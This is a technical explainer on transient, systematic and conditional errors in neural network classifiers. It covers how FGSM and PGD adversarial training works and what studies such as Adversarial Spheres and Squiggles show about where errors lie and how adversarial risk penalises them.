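# Transient and systematic errors in neural networks, and whether adversarial training on small balls removes them

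## What the two kinds of error are, and what training on small balls does

A neural network classifier takes an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and returns a label, such as "cat" or "stop sign". Its output depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure tunes on examples with known labels. Every such classifier makes mistakes. Some mistakes occur at an isolated input whose neighbours are classified correctly. Others cover a whole region, so that a small change to a misclassified input gives another misclassified input.

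In *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021) called the isolated mistakes transient errors, and called a mistake that is present at every input a systematic error. They argued that adversarial training, the usual remedy for errors very close to training examples, causes both kinds, and supported this with tests on a robot that follows a person around. Whether they are right depends partly on experiments and partly on what the two terms mean, which is harder to define than it seems.

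### Losses, balls and adversarial examples

The loss ℓ(y, f(x)) measures how far the network's output f(x) is from the correct answer y. It is close to zero for a good answer and grows as the answer gets worse. Classifiers commonly use cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, 0.5 gives 0.69, and 0.01 gives 4.6. Standard training adjusts the weights to minimise the average loss over the n unmodified training examples.

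That average covers only the training examples, not the inputs between them. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues showed how badly a network can behave on those inputs. They took images that a network classified correctly and used optimisation to find the smallest change that would produce a wrong label of their choosing. They called the results adversarial examples. Changes too small to see made AlexNet, the image classifier that won the 2012 ImageNet competition, label randomly chosen pictures as ostriches. Random noise had nothing like this effect. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, accuracy was still 51% with noise so strong that people could hardly read the digits, but it fell to zero on the adversarial versions, which had far smaller changes.

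A perturbation ball makes "close to" precise by including every input within a fixed distance, the radius ε, of a given input. Most work on images measures distance by the largest change to any single pixel value (the ℓ∞ norm). Each value can then move up or down by up to ε, independently of the others, so the ball is a box. Some papers use ordinary straight-line distance (the ℓ₂ norm) instead. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, pointed out that 8-bit images discard everything finer than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier should not react to changes smaller than that. Researchers often count ε in steps of 1/255. In the ℓ∞ norm, a radius of 8 lets each value move by up to about 3% of its range.

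Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed inputs that the network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly under every perturbation in the ball. *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (Lechner, Amini and colleagues, 2022) notes that deciding whether a ball contains an error is NP-hard. For networks of realistic size, the published robust accuracy therefore usually comes from the strongest attack tried, and the true value can be lower but not higher.

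### How adversarial training works

Adversarial training replaces the loss at each training example with the worst loss in the ball around it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the objective in the min-max form that is now standard. For a finite training set it reads:

min over θ of (1/n) Σᵢ [ max over z with ‖z − xᵢ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(yᵢ, f_θ(z)) ]

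Here θ stands for the weights, xᵢ for a training input and yᵢ for its label, which stays the same throughout the ball. The inner maximum is an attack, which holds the weights fixed and looks for the input z in the ball with the highest loss. The outer minimum is training, which changes the weights to lower the average of these worst losses. In practice the two alternate. The program takes a small batch of examples, searches for a high-loss input near each, and performs one ordinary training step on those inputs. It searches again for each new batch because changing the weights changes which inputs give high loss.

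Finding the inner maximum exactly is out of reach for a large network, so everything depends on the approximation. The cheapest is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues, which takes a single step:

z = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(y, f(x)))

The gradient ∇ₓℓ measures how fast the loss rises as each pixel's value rises. Taking the sign of each entry discards its size, so every pixel moves by the full ε in the direction that increases the loss.

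A classifier with two inputs shows the arithmetic. Its score is s = 3x₁ − 2x₂, and a positive score means the label "yes". The correct label is "yes", and the loss is ln(1 + e⁻ˢ). At the input (0.5, 0.6), the score is 0.3, so the answer is right, and the loss is 0.55. The loss rises when x₁ falls and when x₂ rises, so FGSM with ε = 0.1 moves the input to (0.4, 0.7). There the score is −0.2, so the answer is wrong, and the loss is 0.80. The score has dropped by ε times the sum of the weights' sizes, 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, which is the largest drop possible in the box. The same sum explains why images are easy targets. A digit image has 784 pixels, so if the weights have an average size of 0.05, FGSM with ε = 0.1 shifts the score by 3.9, even though no single pixel changes by much.

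In that example one step is exact because the score is linear. A real network's loss surface is curved, and the direction that is worst at the start may not be worst a little further on. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps of size α, recomputes the gradient each time, and puts the point back into the ball whenever it leaves:

zₜ₊₁ = Π( zₜ + α · sign(∇ ℓ(y, f(zₜ))) )

where Π means "move to the nearest point of the ball". With α = 0.04, the first coordinate in the example would go from 0.50 to 0.46, 0.42 and 0.38, and Π would return the last value to 0.40, the edge of the box.

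Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points in the ball around each of several test images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They took this as evidence that no gradient-based attack would do much better, but conceded that the runs do not exclude isolated maxima with much larger loss. Such maxima matter little for most purposes, but they matter here because a transient error is by definition an isolated spot of high loss, which a gradient search is most likely to miss. If PGD finds no error in a ball, that is decent evidence against a wide error there and weaker evidence against a narrow one.

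Adversarial training works against the attacks it trains on. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked an MNIST network with FGSM at ε = 0.25, and it misclassified 89.4% of the attacked images. A similar but larger network misclassified 17.9% after adversarial training. They also trained control networks on random noise of the same size, and these still failed on 86% to 90% of the attacks. Random changes mostly cancel in the sum over pixels, so training on them helps little compared with training on the worst point in the ball.

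The objective pushes the network towards a constant answer near each training example. Inputs outside all the balls do not appear in the objective, so the network's behaviour on them is a side effect of training.

### The 2021 definitions

Lechner and colleagues start from a data domain 𝔻, a finite set of inputs paired with their correct answers. It is finite because sensor readings and motor commands have finite precision. An answer counts as an error when its loss ℓ exceeds a fixed threshold η > 0.

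A point (x₁, y₁) is a transient error if

ℓ(y₁, f(x₁)) > η, and ℓ(y₂, f(x₂)) < η for all (x₂, y₂) with 0 < ‖x₂ − x₁‖ ≤ d.

In words: the network is wrong at x₁ and right at every other input within distance d. (They write ε for this distance as well as for the training radius, but nothing forces the two to be equal.)

The network suffers from a systematic error if

ℓ(y, f(x)) > η for all (x, y) in 𝔻.

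So it is wrong on every input there is.

A part D of the data domain 𝔻 is a conditional error if the average loss over D is above η while the average loss over the rest of 𝔻 is below η. The network does badly under the condition that the input belongs to D, and acceptably otherwise.

One simple task can show all three. Suppose a distance sensor gives whole-number readings from 0 to 100, and a robot's correct speed is a tenth of the reading, so y = x/10. Let the loss be the absolute difference between the speed the network outputs and the correct speed, with η = 1 and d = 3.

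| Network | What it outputs | Loss | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The correct speed, except 9 instead of 4 at reading 40 | 5 at reading 40, 0 elsewhere | Transient |
| B | 2 too much at every reading | 2 everywhere | Systematic (strict sense) |
| C | 2 too much at readings 60 to 79, 0.3 too much elsewhere | 2 inside, 0.3 outside | Conditional |

The conditional definition uses averages, so a set of readings can qualify even if the network is right on many of them. If network C were 4 too high at the even readings between 60 and 79 and exactly right at the odd ones, its average loss over that stretch would still be 2, and the stretch would still qualify. Network A has a conditional error too. The reading 40 qualifies by itself, with an average loss of 5. The set 40, 41, 42, 43 also qualifies, with an average of 1.25, although the network is right on three of the four, so the borders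 of a conditional error are not unique.

That transient errors count as conditional is no accident. Lechner and colleagues state as a proposition that both other kinds are special cases. A transient error is a conditional error whose region is one point and whose "rest of the domain" is just the neighbours of that point. A systematic error is a conditional error whose region is all of 𝔻. (The rest of the domain is then empty and has no average, so the second condition has to count as met by default.)

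Their argument relies heavily on the proposition. They first derive, under several assumptions, that training a network to respect given sets of inputs tends to cause conditional errors. They then use the proposition to conclude that adversarial training, where the sets are small and spread across the domain, can lead to transient and systematic errors. This conclusion does not follow. Even if every transient error is a conditional error, a method that causes conditional errors need not cause transient ones, just as something that causes road accidents need not cause bicycle accidents. The claim that adversarial training produces both kinds of error therefore needs experimental evidence.

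The strict definition of a systematic error is also too narrow for most uses of the term. A speed controller with a badly calibrated output can be wrong at every reading, but a classifier that is wrong on every input has a clean accuracy of zero, and nobody would deploy it. The failures that worry people are confined to a region of inputs, as when a car cannot cope with night driving or a medical classifier fails on one group of patients. Formally, these are conditional errors. It makes sense to call any error that covers a whole region systematic, and to add "in the strict sense" where the 2021 definition applies. The formal term "conditional" is broader still, since it also includes errors at single points and in regions that the network gets partly right.

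### Why an error is never a single point

On continuous inputs, the transient error as defined cannot exist. Suppose that the inputs form a continuous space, that the network and its loss are continuous, and that the correct label does not change near x₁. Let the loss at x₁ exceed the threshold by an amount m, so that it equals η + m, and let the loss change by at most L per unit of distance. A number L with this property is a Lipschitz constant. Then for any input x near x₁,

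loss at x ≥ η + m − L‖x − x₁‖,

and the right-hand side is above η as long as ‖x − x₁‖ < m/L. The network is wrong throughout a ball of radius m/L. A transient error requires every other input within distance d to be fine, and however small d is, some of those inputs lie inside the ball. With a loss of 5, a threshold of 1 and L = 200, every input within 0.02 of the error is an error as well.

The argument also applies to misclassification, where an answer is either right or wrong. If a wrong label scores higher than the correct label at x₁, it also scores higher throughout a small neighbourhood of x₁, because the scores are continuous.

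The minimum size of the neighbourhood depends on L, which is hard to determine. In *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, Khromov and Singh (2023) trained a small classifier on points in a square 10 units wide and bounded the Lipschitz constant of its output between 136 and 389. Sampling a million points gave an estimate of 144. If we assume for simplicity that the loss changes no faster than the output, an error that exceeds the threshold by 1 fills a disc of radius at least 1/389, or 0.0026, and more plausibly 1/144, or 0.0069. The smaller disc covers about one five-millionth of the square, so it is easy to miss.

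For large networks, the argument proves that an error has some width but gives little information about how much. Szegedy and colleagues computed an upper bound for each layer of AlexNet, and the product of these bounds is roughly 790,000, even without the network's normalisation layers. *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) gives a much tighter analytical bound for AlexNet, 2,510, but its numerical estimate from 500 images is 1.44. For ResNet50, a deeper image network, Khromov and Singh found upper and lower bounds about 40 orders of magnitude apart.

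Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial examples are extremely rare and yet dense, like the rational numbers among the reals, so that one lies next to almost every test image. This can't be literally true of a continuous network, because rational numbers are single points, whereas the network's errors fill regions with some width. At most, the errors could form a great many very small pockets. Goodfellow and colleagues rejected even this weaker version, because when they moved an MNIST image step by step along its FGSM direction, the wrong answers occupied long, unbroken stretches of the line. They attributed this to networks behaving almost linearly, but *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports marked non-linearity even within small perturbations, and more of it along the FGSM direction than along random ones. That weakens their explanation, but the finding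 of unbroken stretches doesn't depend on it.

Tabacof and Valle (2015), in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, measured the pockets in another way. For each of three classifiers, two on MNIST and one on ImageNet photographs, they made 125 adversarial images, added random noise of varying strength to each, and checked 100 noisy copies at every strength. Moving the images completely out of the wrong region took considerably stronger noise than the distortion that had put them there, so the wrong regions were real regions. They were less stable than the correct ones around them, because the unperturbed images tolerated still more noise. An image can stay in a pocket under random noise even if the pocket is very thin along a few directions, because in a space with thousands of dimensions a random direction almost never coincides with one particular direction.

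Finite precision makes the definition of a transient error workable. If the data domain is a grid of possible readings, an error pocket narrower than the grid spacing can contain at most one reading. Suppose an error in the small classifier fills a disc of radius 0.0069. If the sensor works in steps of 0.01, only the central reading is wrong, and the error is transient for a suitable d. With steps of 0.001, the disc contains six more readings on either side of the centre along each axis, and the error is no longer transient for the same d, even though the network has not changed. Transient and systematic errors are therefore the two ends of a scale of size that runs from single grid points to the whole data domain. An error's place on that scale depends on the measuring grid as well as the network.

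### What must be fixed before an error has a kind

In a two-class problem with cross-entropy loss, the natural threshold is ln 2, or about 0.69, because the loss exceeds it exactly when the correct label gets a probability below one half. With three or more classes, no single threshold separates right predictions from wrong ones. If the correct label has probability 0.4, the prediction is right when two other labels have 0.3 each, but wrong when one other label has 0.6. Most studies of classifiers avoid this problem by counting misclassifications.

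The distance d has to be chosen carefully. If d is smaller than the grid spacing, an input has no neighbours within distance d, so the second condition holds trivially and every error is transient. Network B in the table would then have 101 transient errors and a strict systematic error at the same time. As d grows, there are soon too many neighbours to check. A 784-pixel image with no pixel at its minimum or maximum value has 3⁷⁸⁴ − 1 neighbours within one step per pixel, a number with 375 digits. Researchers therefore use attacks or noise to infer that an image is a transient error, or infer it, as Lechner and colleagues did with their robot, from how failures are spread over test situations.

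Under the 2021 definitions, whether an adversarial example counts as an error depends on the data domain 𝔻. If 𝔻 contains only images that a camera could plausibly produce, many adversarial examples fall outside it and are not errors of any kind. If 𝔻 contains every combination of pixel values, most of it is meaningless static with no correct label.

The hardest thing to fix is the correct label of a perturbed input. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted the literature into three definitions of an adversarial example. Let x be the original input and z the perturbed one:

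- Prediction change: the network's answer at z differs from its own answer at x.
- Corrupted instance: the network's answer at z differs from the correct label of x.
- Error region: the network's answer at z differs from the correct label of z.

Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) observe in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* that the three definitions nearly agree when a classifier is accurate and small perturbations leave the correct label unchanged. Outside those conditions, the definitions can differ widely, as in this example of a type of rule that Diochnos and colleagues analysed. Suppose the correct answer is "yes" when ten particular switches are all on, and a learned classifier answers "yes" only when those ten and twenty others are all on. On random settings, the classifier is wrong about once in a thousand times. An attacker has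 to flip 15 switches on average to change its answer, but only about five to make it wrong. Turning on whichever of the ten are off makes the correct answer "yes", while the classifier still answers "no". The prediction-change definition does not count this as a successful attack, because the classifier's prediction has not changed.

The corrupted-instance definition can fail in the opposite direction, by counting errors against a perfect classifier. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a label that depends on whether a string of bits has an odd or even number of ones. Flipping one bit changes the correct label, so every ball contains a point where the correct function differs from the original label, and the definition counts an error on every input. Gourdeau and colleagues therefore prefer the error-region definition. In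 practice, however, perturbed inputs usually have no labels, so the error under that definition usually can't be measured (Wang, Webb and Rainforth, 2019, *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*).

The 2021 paper uses two of these conventions. Its definition of a transient error uses the error-region view, in which each neighbour has its own correct answer. Its adversarial training objective uses the corrupted-instance view, in which every point in the ball is given the same answer as the example at its centre. Goodfellow and colleagues compared this to a labeller who copies labels from nearby points. The difference hardly matters on small balls around photographs, because an imperceptible change to a photograph does not change the correct answer.

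For the robot's distance sensor, the source of the labels matters once the balls grow. If labels come from the centre, a ball of radius 15 around the reading 40 labels the reading 55 with a speed of 4, although the correct speed there is 5.5. A flawless controller then has a worst-case loss of 1.5 in that ball, which is above the threshold, so training will push it away from the right answer. If the ball covers all the readings, the flawless controller has an average worst-case loss of about 7.5, while a controller that always outputs 5 has a loss of only 2.5. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) gives the general result. When the ball is the whole space, a constant function minimises the risk if labels come from the centre, while the correct function minimises it if each point keeps its own label.

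## Spheres and drawn curves: where errors lie when the right answer is known everywhere

Perturbed photographs rarely come with correct labels of their own, but in two artificial tasks, a formula or a short program gives the correct label of every input. In both tasks, standard training produced very accurate networks that still had an error close to almost every input. The errors lay in different kinds of places in the two tasks.

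### Two spheres in 500 dimensions

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, trained networks on a task now known as Adversarial Spheres. Each input is a point in 500-dimensional space that lies, with equal probability, on one of two concentric spheres, of radius 1 and 1.3. Its label is the sphere it lies on.

The main network had two hidden layers and trained on 50 million different points. It then classified 10 million new random points from each sphere without error. A modified PGD attack still found mistakes. After each step, the attack projected the point back onto its original sphere instead of into a ball, so the correct label never changed and every point along the way was a legitimate input. Starting from random points on the inner sphere, the attack reached an error at an average distance of 0.18. For comparison,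 the two closest of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

Gilmer and colleagues also drew flat slices through the space, in which each sphere appears as a circle. The network's boundary ran between the circles in a slice along two random directions, but in a slice along two directions from the attack, the network misclassified the entire outer circle. An error region can therefore circle a sphere and still cover so little of its surface that millions of random samples miss the region.

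A simpler network shows how such errors arise. Its boundary is the set of points where

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² = 1,

where z is the input in rotated coordinates and training sets the coefficients α. The network is right everywhere exactly when every coefficient lies between 1/1.3², or 0.59, and 1. With unlimited training data it reached that state. With a million examples, well over half of the coefficients ended up outside the range, yet the estimated error rate was no higher than one in 100 billion. A typical input spreads its length over all 500 axes, so coefficients that are too large and too small cancel out. Only an input that lies mostly along a few bad axes exposes them. If α₁ is 1.2, the inner-sphere point (1, 0, …, 0) gets a score of 1.2, and the network assigns it to the outer sphere.

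Standard training does not fix this, because it minimises the average loss. When the researchers started the network with perfect coefficients and trained it, the average loss fell further while the worst loss rose steeply. After 1,000 steps, the attack found errors again.

### Why a tiny error rate puts an error near every input

Let μ be the share of the inner sphere that a network misclassifies, and n the number of dimensions. Gilmer and colleagues proved that the average distance from a random point on the sphere to the nearest error is at most about

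Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n.

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations from the mean below which a share p of a bell curve lies, so Φ⁻¹(0.999) is 3.09. The formula has no term for the network or for how its errors are arranged.

The proof uses an isoperimetric inequality, a theorem about which shapes have the least edge for their size. Any set of errors can be widened by adding every point within a distance t of it. The faster the widened set fills the sphere as t increases, the closer the errors are to a random point. Widening adds area along the edge, so a set with a ragged outline or many separate pieces grows quickly. A cap, the part of a sphere cut off by a plane, grows the slowest of all sets of the same size. Errors that form a single cap are therefore as far as possible from a random point, on average.

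In 500 dimensions, even the cap is close to a typical point. A random point's coordinate along any axis has mean zero and standard deviation 1/√500, or 0.045. A cap that holds 0.1% of the sphere starts 3.09 standard deviations out along its axis, at a coordinate of 0.138. A typical point has a coordinate near zero, so it is only about 0.14 away from an error. On an ordinary three-dimensional sphere, a cap with the same share is a small spot around a pole, and a typical point is about 1.5 away along the surface.

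Splitting the same 0.1% error among 100 caps on perpendicular axes reduces the average distance to the nearest error from 0.14 to about 0.08. Lowering the error rate increases the distance only slowly. To double it from 0.14 to 0.28, a single cap has to shrink from one input in a thousand to about one in three billion.

Sixty networks of three designs, trained on anything from 1,000 examples to an unlimited supply, came close to the single-cap limit whenever their error rate was high enough to measure. Their errors were therefore not scattered much more than necessary. The main network did a little worse. Its error rate was below one in ten million, so if its errors formed a single cap, they would lie at least 0.23 away, but they were 0.18 away.

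An error in a cap is not transient, since the cap is one connected region. Yet in the 0.1% example, the average error is only 0.012 from correctly classified inputs outside the cap, because almost all of a cap's area in 500 dimensions is near its edge. A correctly classified input right beside an error therefore does not show that the error is isolated.

The bound applies to data spread evenly in all directions, which real images are not. On MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a set containing 1% of the images at an average distance of 6.59 from the rest of the data. A real network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of 1.3. Geometry alone does not force errors to be that close, so adversarial training could push them away without lowering the error rate. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested the assumption behind such bounds on larger photographs and found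 that each class occupied a volume that shrank at least exponentially as resolution rose. A bound of this kind then gave no information, yet errors still got closer. For one classifier of vegetable seeds, the mean squared change per pixel that was enough to fool it on 90% of images fell tenfold as image width rose from 64 to 400 pixels. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues do not settle whether the data or the networks cause this.

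### Why random perturbations miss what a gradient finds

The sphere network passed 20 million random tests and failed almost every directed one. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, derived how large this gap is. Suppose that a flat boundary passes an input at distance ε, and that the network is wrong everywhere beyond it. Now draw a random perturbation from a ball of radius δ around the input. The probability that it crosses the boundary is at most

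½ (1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2).

CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has n = 3,072. For perturbations up to twice the distance to the nearest error, the probability is below 10⁻¹⁹⁰. For perturbations up to ten times that distance, it is about one in ten million, even though half the space is on the wrong side.

A random step spreads its length across all n directions, so only about 1/√n of that length (here 1/55) points towards the boundary. The gradient takes one computation and, where the boundary is flat, points along the shortest path across it.

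Sutton and colleagues checked this on networks that separate two CIFAR-10 classes. For a typical pair of classes, a gradient attack succeeded on 90% of test images. They then tried 2,000 random perturbations on each vulnerable image. When the perturbations could be up to twice as long as the smallest successful attack, at least one caused an error on 0.17% of these images. The figure was 2.6% at five times the length and 41% at ten times. For ResNet50 on ImageNet, whose inputs have 150,528 values, perturbations up to ten times as long succeeded on only 2.5% of the vulnerable images.

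The CIFAR-10 failure rates are far higher than a flat boundary would allow, which is about one image in 5,000 at ten times the length. Real boundaries must curve around the image or approach it from several sides, although the attack may also have overestimated the shortest distance. Either way, a network can classify thousands of random perturbations correctly and still have an error a tenth as far away.

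### Drawn curves

*When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) introduces Squiggles, a task closer to ordinary image recognition. Each input is a 60-by-60-pixel drawing of a curve, and the network must decide whether the curve crosses itself. A program turns a list of random numbers into 100 points along a curve, draws them, and calculates from the points whether there is a crossing, so correct labels take almost no effort to produce. Kindermans and Staats trained a ResNet-34, a common image network, on 66 million drawings without repeating any, and it classified 98.75% of new drawings correctly.

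The program also provides a way to measure how hard a drawing is. Changing the list of numbers slightly changes the curve slightly, and a large enough change makes a crossing appear or disappear. The size of the smallest such change found by a search serves as the drawing's distance from the true boundary between the classes. Only 6% of ordinary drawings lay within the shortest tested distance of this boundary, but 53% of the misclassified ones did. The network's ordinary errors thus cluster near the true boundary, and people also find many of the misclassified drawings hard.

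Attacks on the pixels produced errors in very different places. A barely visible change, with an ℓ₂ length of 0.15, cut accuracy to 12.86%. The successfully attacked drawings were no closer to the true boundary than drawings in general, so attacks succeeded on curves with one big, obvious loop about as readily as on doubtful cases.

Kindermans and Staats then restricted the attack to realistic inputs by changing the list of numbers instead of the pixels. Every result was therefore a real drawing, and the program recalculated the correct label each time. Even at its most damaging size, this attack left accuracy at 94.8%, with over 90% fewer adversarial errors than the pixel attack. The comparison is rough because changes to the numbers and changes to the pixels have no common scale. But larger changes to the numbers did not help the attack, since they often altered the true label or made the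 drawing easier to classify. The remaining errors lay closer to the true boundary than ordinary drawings do.

On the spheres, by contrast, an attack confined to genuine inputs found errors almost everywhere. The difference probably arises because the training data leave out many more directions for the drawings than for the spheres. Each drawing is defined by a hundred points, which have 200 coordinates, so the drawings can vary in at most 200 independent ways, while their 3,600 pixels can vary in 3,600. Training examples contain no information about the other directions, and pixel attacks exploit them. The spheres leave out only one direction, towards or away from the centre. If the data domain included only genuine drawings, most of the pixel errors would not count as errors.

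Kindermans and Staats also added independent Gaussian noise to each pixel of the training drawings. When the noise had a standard deviation of 0.08, accuracy under the same pixel attack rose from 12.86% to 92.84%. The remaining errors lay near the true boundary, much like ordinary test errors.

This seems to contradict the result of Goodfellow and colleagues, whose noise-trained networks failed on nearly all attacks, but their noise was no larger than the attack. The noise on the drawings had a typical length of 4.8, 32 times the attack's length of 0.15. That noise is spread over 3,600 directions, so it moves an image by about 0.08 along any one of them. If a flat boundary lies 0.15 from the image, about 3% of the noisy copies fall on the wrong side, and training on those copies pushes the boundary back.

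However, large noise is not a general remedy. When Sutton and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with it, the networks remained about as vulnerable as before and lost a good deal of accuracy. Even on Squiggles, which has a nearly unlimited supply of correctly labelled examples, the protection weakened at 120 by 120 pixels, where an attack of the same strength per pixel cut accuracy to 88.52%. The volume that the noisy examples have to cover grows exponentially with the size of the attack.

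### Pockets or regions

Early work on adversarial examples disagreed about the shape of the regions that contain them. Szegedy and colleagues inferred that these regions are rare pockets, because small adversarial changes cause errors far more often than random noise does. The bound for a flat boundary greatly weakens this evidence, because a network that is wrong on an entire half of the space would show the same contrast.

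Goodfellow and colleagues argued that errors occupy broad, connected regions. They pointed to the unbroken stretches of wrong answers along the gradient direction and to the fact that images made to fool one network often fool another. When a deep network and a simple linear classifier both failed on an adversarial image, the linear classifier gave the same wrong label as the deep network 84.6% of the time. If errors lay in tiny pockets at precise locations, there would be no obvious reason for the pockets of two separately trained classifiers to coincide.

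An experiment by Szegedy and colleagues supports their opponents' view that the errors are not small pockets. They trained two networks on separate halves of MNIST and made adversarial images for one of them. The other network misclassified 5.9% of these images. They then enlarged each change without altering its direction, from about 0.06 to 0.1 per pixel. The first network was still wrong on every image, and the second was wrong on 43%. If the errors had been small pockets, the larger changes should have moved many images past them.

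Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues also found evidence for broad regions of error in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026). They searched for the nearest decision boundary around each of 100 CIFAR-10 images, then repeated the search in directions perpendicular to all the earlier ones until they had 50 directions. At an ℓ₂ distance of 0.25, or about one brightness step in 255 per pixel value, a standard network's accuracy was 2% along the nearest direction and only 10% along the tenth. Random directions between the 50 usually met the boundary at similar distances, so the wrong answers lie in a broad region near the image, not in 50 separate spikes.

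Their method has two limits. They counted only crossings within the valid range of pixel values, which excluded up to 60% of the random directions for the standard network. They also measured the distance to the boundary but not the depth of the misclassified region behind it. On MNIST, most of the adversarial images they found lay in thin regions between the boundary and the limits of the pixel range.

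Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, measured the regions by generating images inside them. They started from pure noise and followed the gradient until a standard CIFAR-10 network assigned each image to a chosen class with more than 90% confidence. For each class, the resulting images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, while real photographs of a class vary in about 10 by the same measure. Noise itself varies in every dimension, so the high figure partly reflects how little the images had to change. The small size of that change also implies that every class has a region close to almost any starting point.

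Small pockets may still exist alongside the broad regions, but random sampling cannot show that an error lies in one. Suppose the errors form a long, thin tube through the space of CIFAR-10 images. A random step from a point inside the tube goes almost entirely sideways, with only 1/55 of its length along the tube. Thousands of such steps would all end on correctly classified images, so the error would look isolated even though it lies on an unbroken line of errors.

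## The ideal robust classifier: what an isolated error costs and what a wide one costs

The sphere networks had an error close to almost every input, but those errors covered so little of the data that standard training hardly penalised them. Adversarial training penalises an error according to how much data lies near it. The effect is easiest to calculate for an ideal classifier, which minimises the adversarial loss exactly and has unlimited data and no restriction on the shape of its decision regions.

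### Adversarial risk as a sum of two masses

Suppose a classifier labels each input 0 or 1. Let A be the set of inputs it labels 1, and B the set it labels 0. For any set S, let ρ₀(S) be the probability that a random input belongs to class 0 and lies in S, and define ρ₁(S) in the same way for class 1. The standard risk, which is the probability that the classifier mislabels a random input, is ρ₀(A) + ρ₁(B). The Bayes classifier minimises this risk by giving each input its most probable label.

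Under attack, an input also counts as an error if any point within ε of it has the wrong label. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, accordingly write the adversarial risk as

ρ₀(A^ε) + ρ₁(B^ε),

where the superscript ε widens a set by adding every point within distance ε of it. The first term is the mass of class 0 that lies in or near the region labelled 1, and the second is the mass of class 1 in or near the region labelled 0. As in the usual training objective, every point in a ball has the label of the ball's centre.

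In a simple example, inputs are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 1, all belong to class 0, and ε = 0.01. A classifier labels them correctly except on one interval of length ℓ, which is at least 0.01 from each end of the line. The classifier's standard risk is ℓ. Its adversarial risk also includes inputs within 0.01 of the interval on either side, so it is ℓ + 0.02.

| Length of the error | Standard risk | Adversarial risk | Change |
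|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (a single point) | 0 | 0.02 | From free to 0.02 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.021 | 21 times as high |
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 | Doubled |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 4% higher |

Fifty isolated wrong points spaced 0.02 apart would leave the standard risk at zero but raise the adversarial risk to 1, because every input would be within 0.01 of an error. The adversarial objective adds almost no incentive to shrink a wide error. Shortening the error from 0.5 to 0.4 lowers both risks by 0.1, and the adversarial risk stays 0.02 above the standard risk until the whole error is gone.

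The extra adversarial risk comes from the error's edge. *Uniform Convergence of Adversarially Robust Classifiers* (Morris and Murray, 2024) uses an equivalent formula in which the adversarial risk equals the standard risk plus ε times a perimeter, which measures how much data lies close to the boundary between A and B. In one dimension every interval has two ends, so the extra risk is always 0.02. In more dimensions it depends on the error's shape. In the 500-dimensional sphere task, a single wrong point has almost no data within 0.14 of it, but a cap that holds 0.1% of the sphere has about half the sphere within that distance, so its risk rises from 0.001 to about 0.5. A single wrong point in d dimensions adds a risk of order ε^d. With evenly spread data and the ℓ∞ norm, ε = 0.01 gives 0.0004 in two dimensions and about 10⁻¹⁷ in ten. Adversarial training on high-dimensional data therefore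 strongly penalizes errors with a long edge but barely penalizes a single isolated point.

The added penalty also depends on the attack being worst-case. Morris and Murray consider a milder objective that counts an input as an error only if more than a fixed fraction of random perturbations change its label. A single wrong point doesn't affect that fraction, so isolated errors still add no penalty.

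### Correct exceptions that the objective removes

Even a correct boundary adds to adversarial risk. Suppose inputs between 0.30 and 0.33 belong to class 1 and the rest of the line belongs to class 0, with equal density everywhere. A classifier that labels this island correctly has zero standard risk, but its adversarial risk is 0.04 because an attack succeeds on the 0.01 of inputs on each side of both ends. A classifier that labels everything 0 gets only the island wrong, so its adversarial risk is 0.03. The ideal robust classifier therefore misclassifies the whole island.

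With equal densities, the same happens to every island shorter than 4ε. Moving the ends of the labelled region does not help, because each move exposes as many inputs to perturbation as it protects. A denser island can survive at a shorter length. If it is twice as dense as its surroundings, the limit falls to 2ε, because the classifier can extend the island's label outwards by ε at each end, leaving only the sparser inputs around it exposed.

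On a grid of readings, this arithmetic can produce an error that exactly meets the 2021 definition of transient. Suppose all readings are equally likely, an attack can move a reading by one step, and a single reading has a different correct label from its neighbours. A classifier that is right everywhere is open to attack at three readings, the exceptional one and the two beside it. A classifier that gives the exceptional reading its neighbours' label is wrong only at that reading, so it is the minimiser.

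This supports Lechner and colleagues' claim that adversarial training can cause transient errors, without relying on their theorem on safety domains. But it applies only where the correct answer itself has a narrow exception. Such exceptions should be rare among photographs when changes of size ε are too small to see, and they become more likely as the balls grow.

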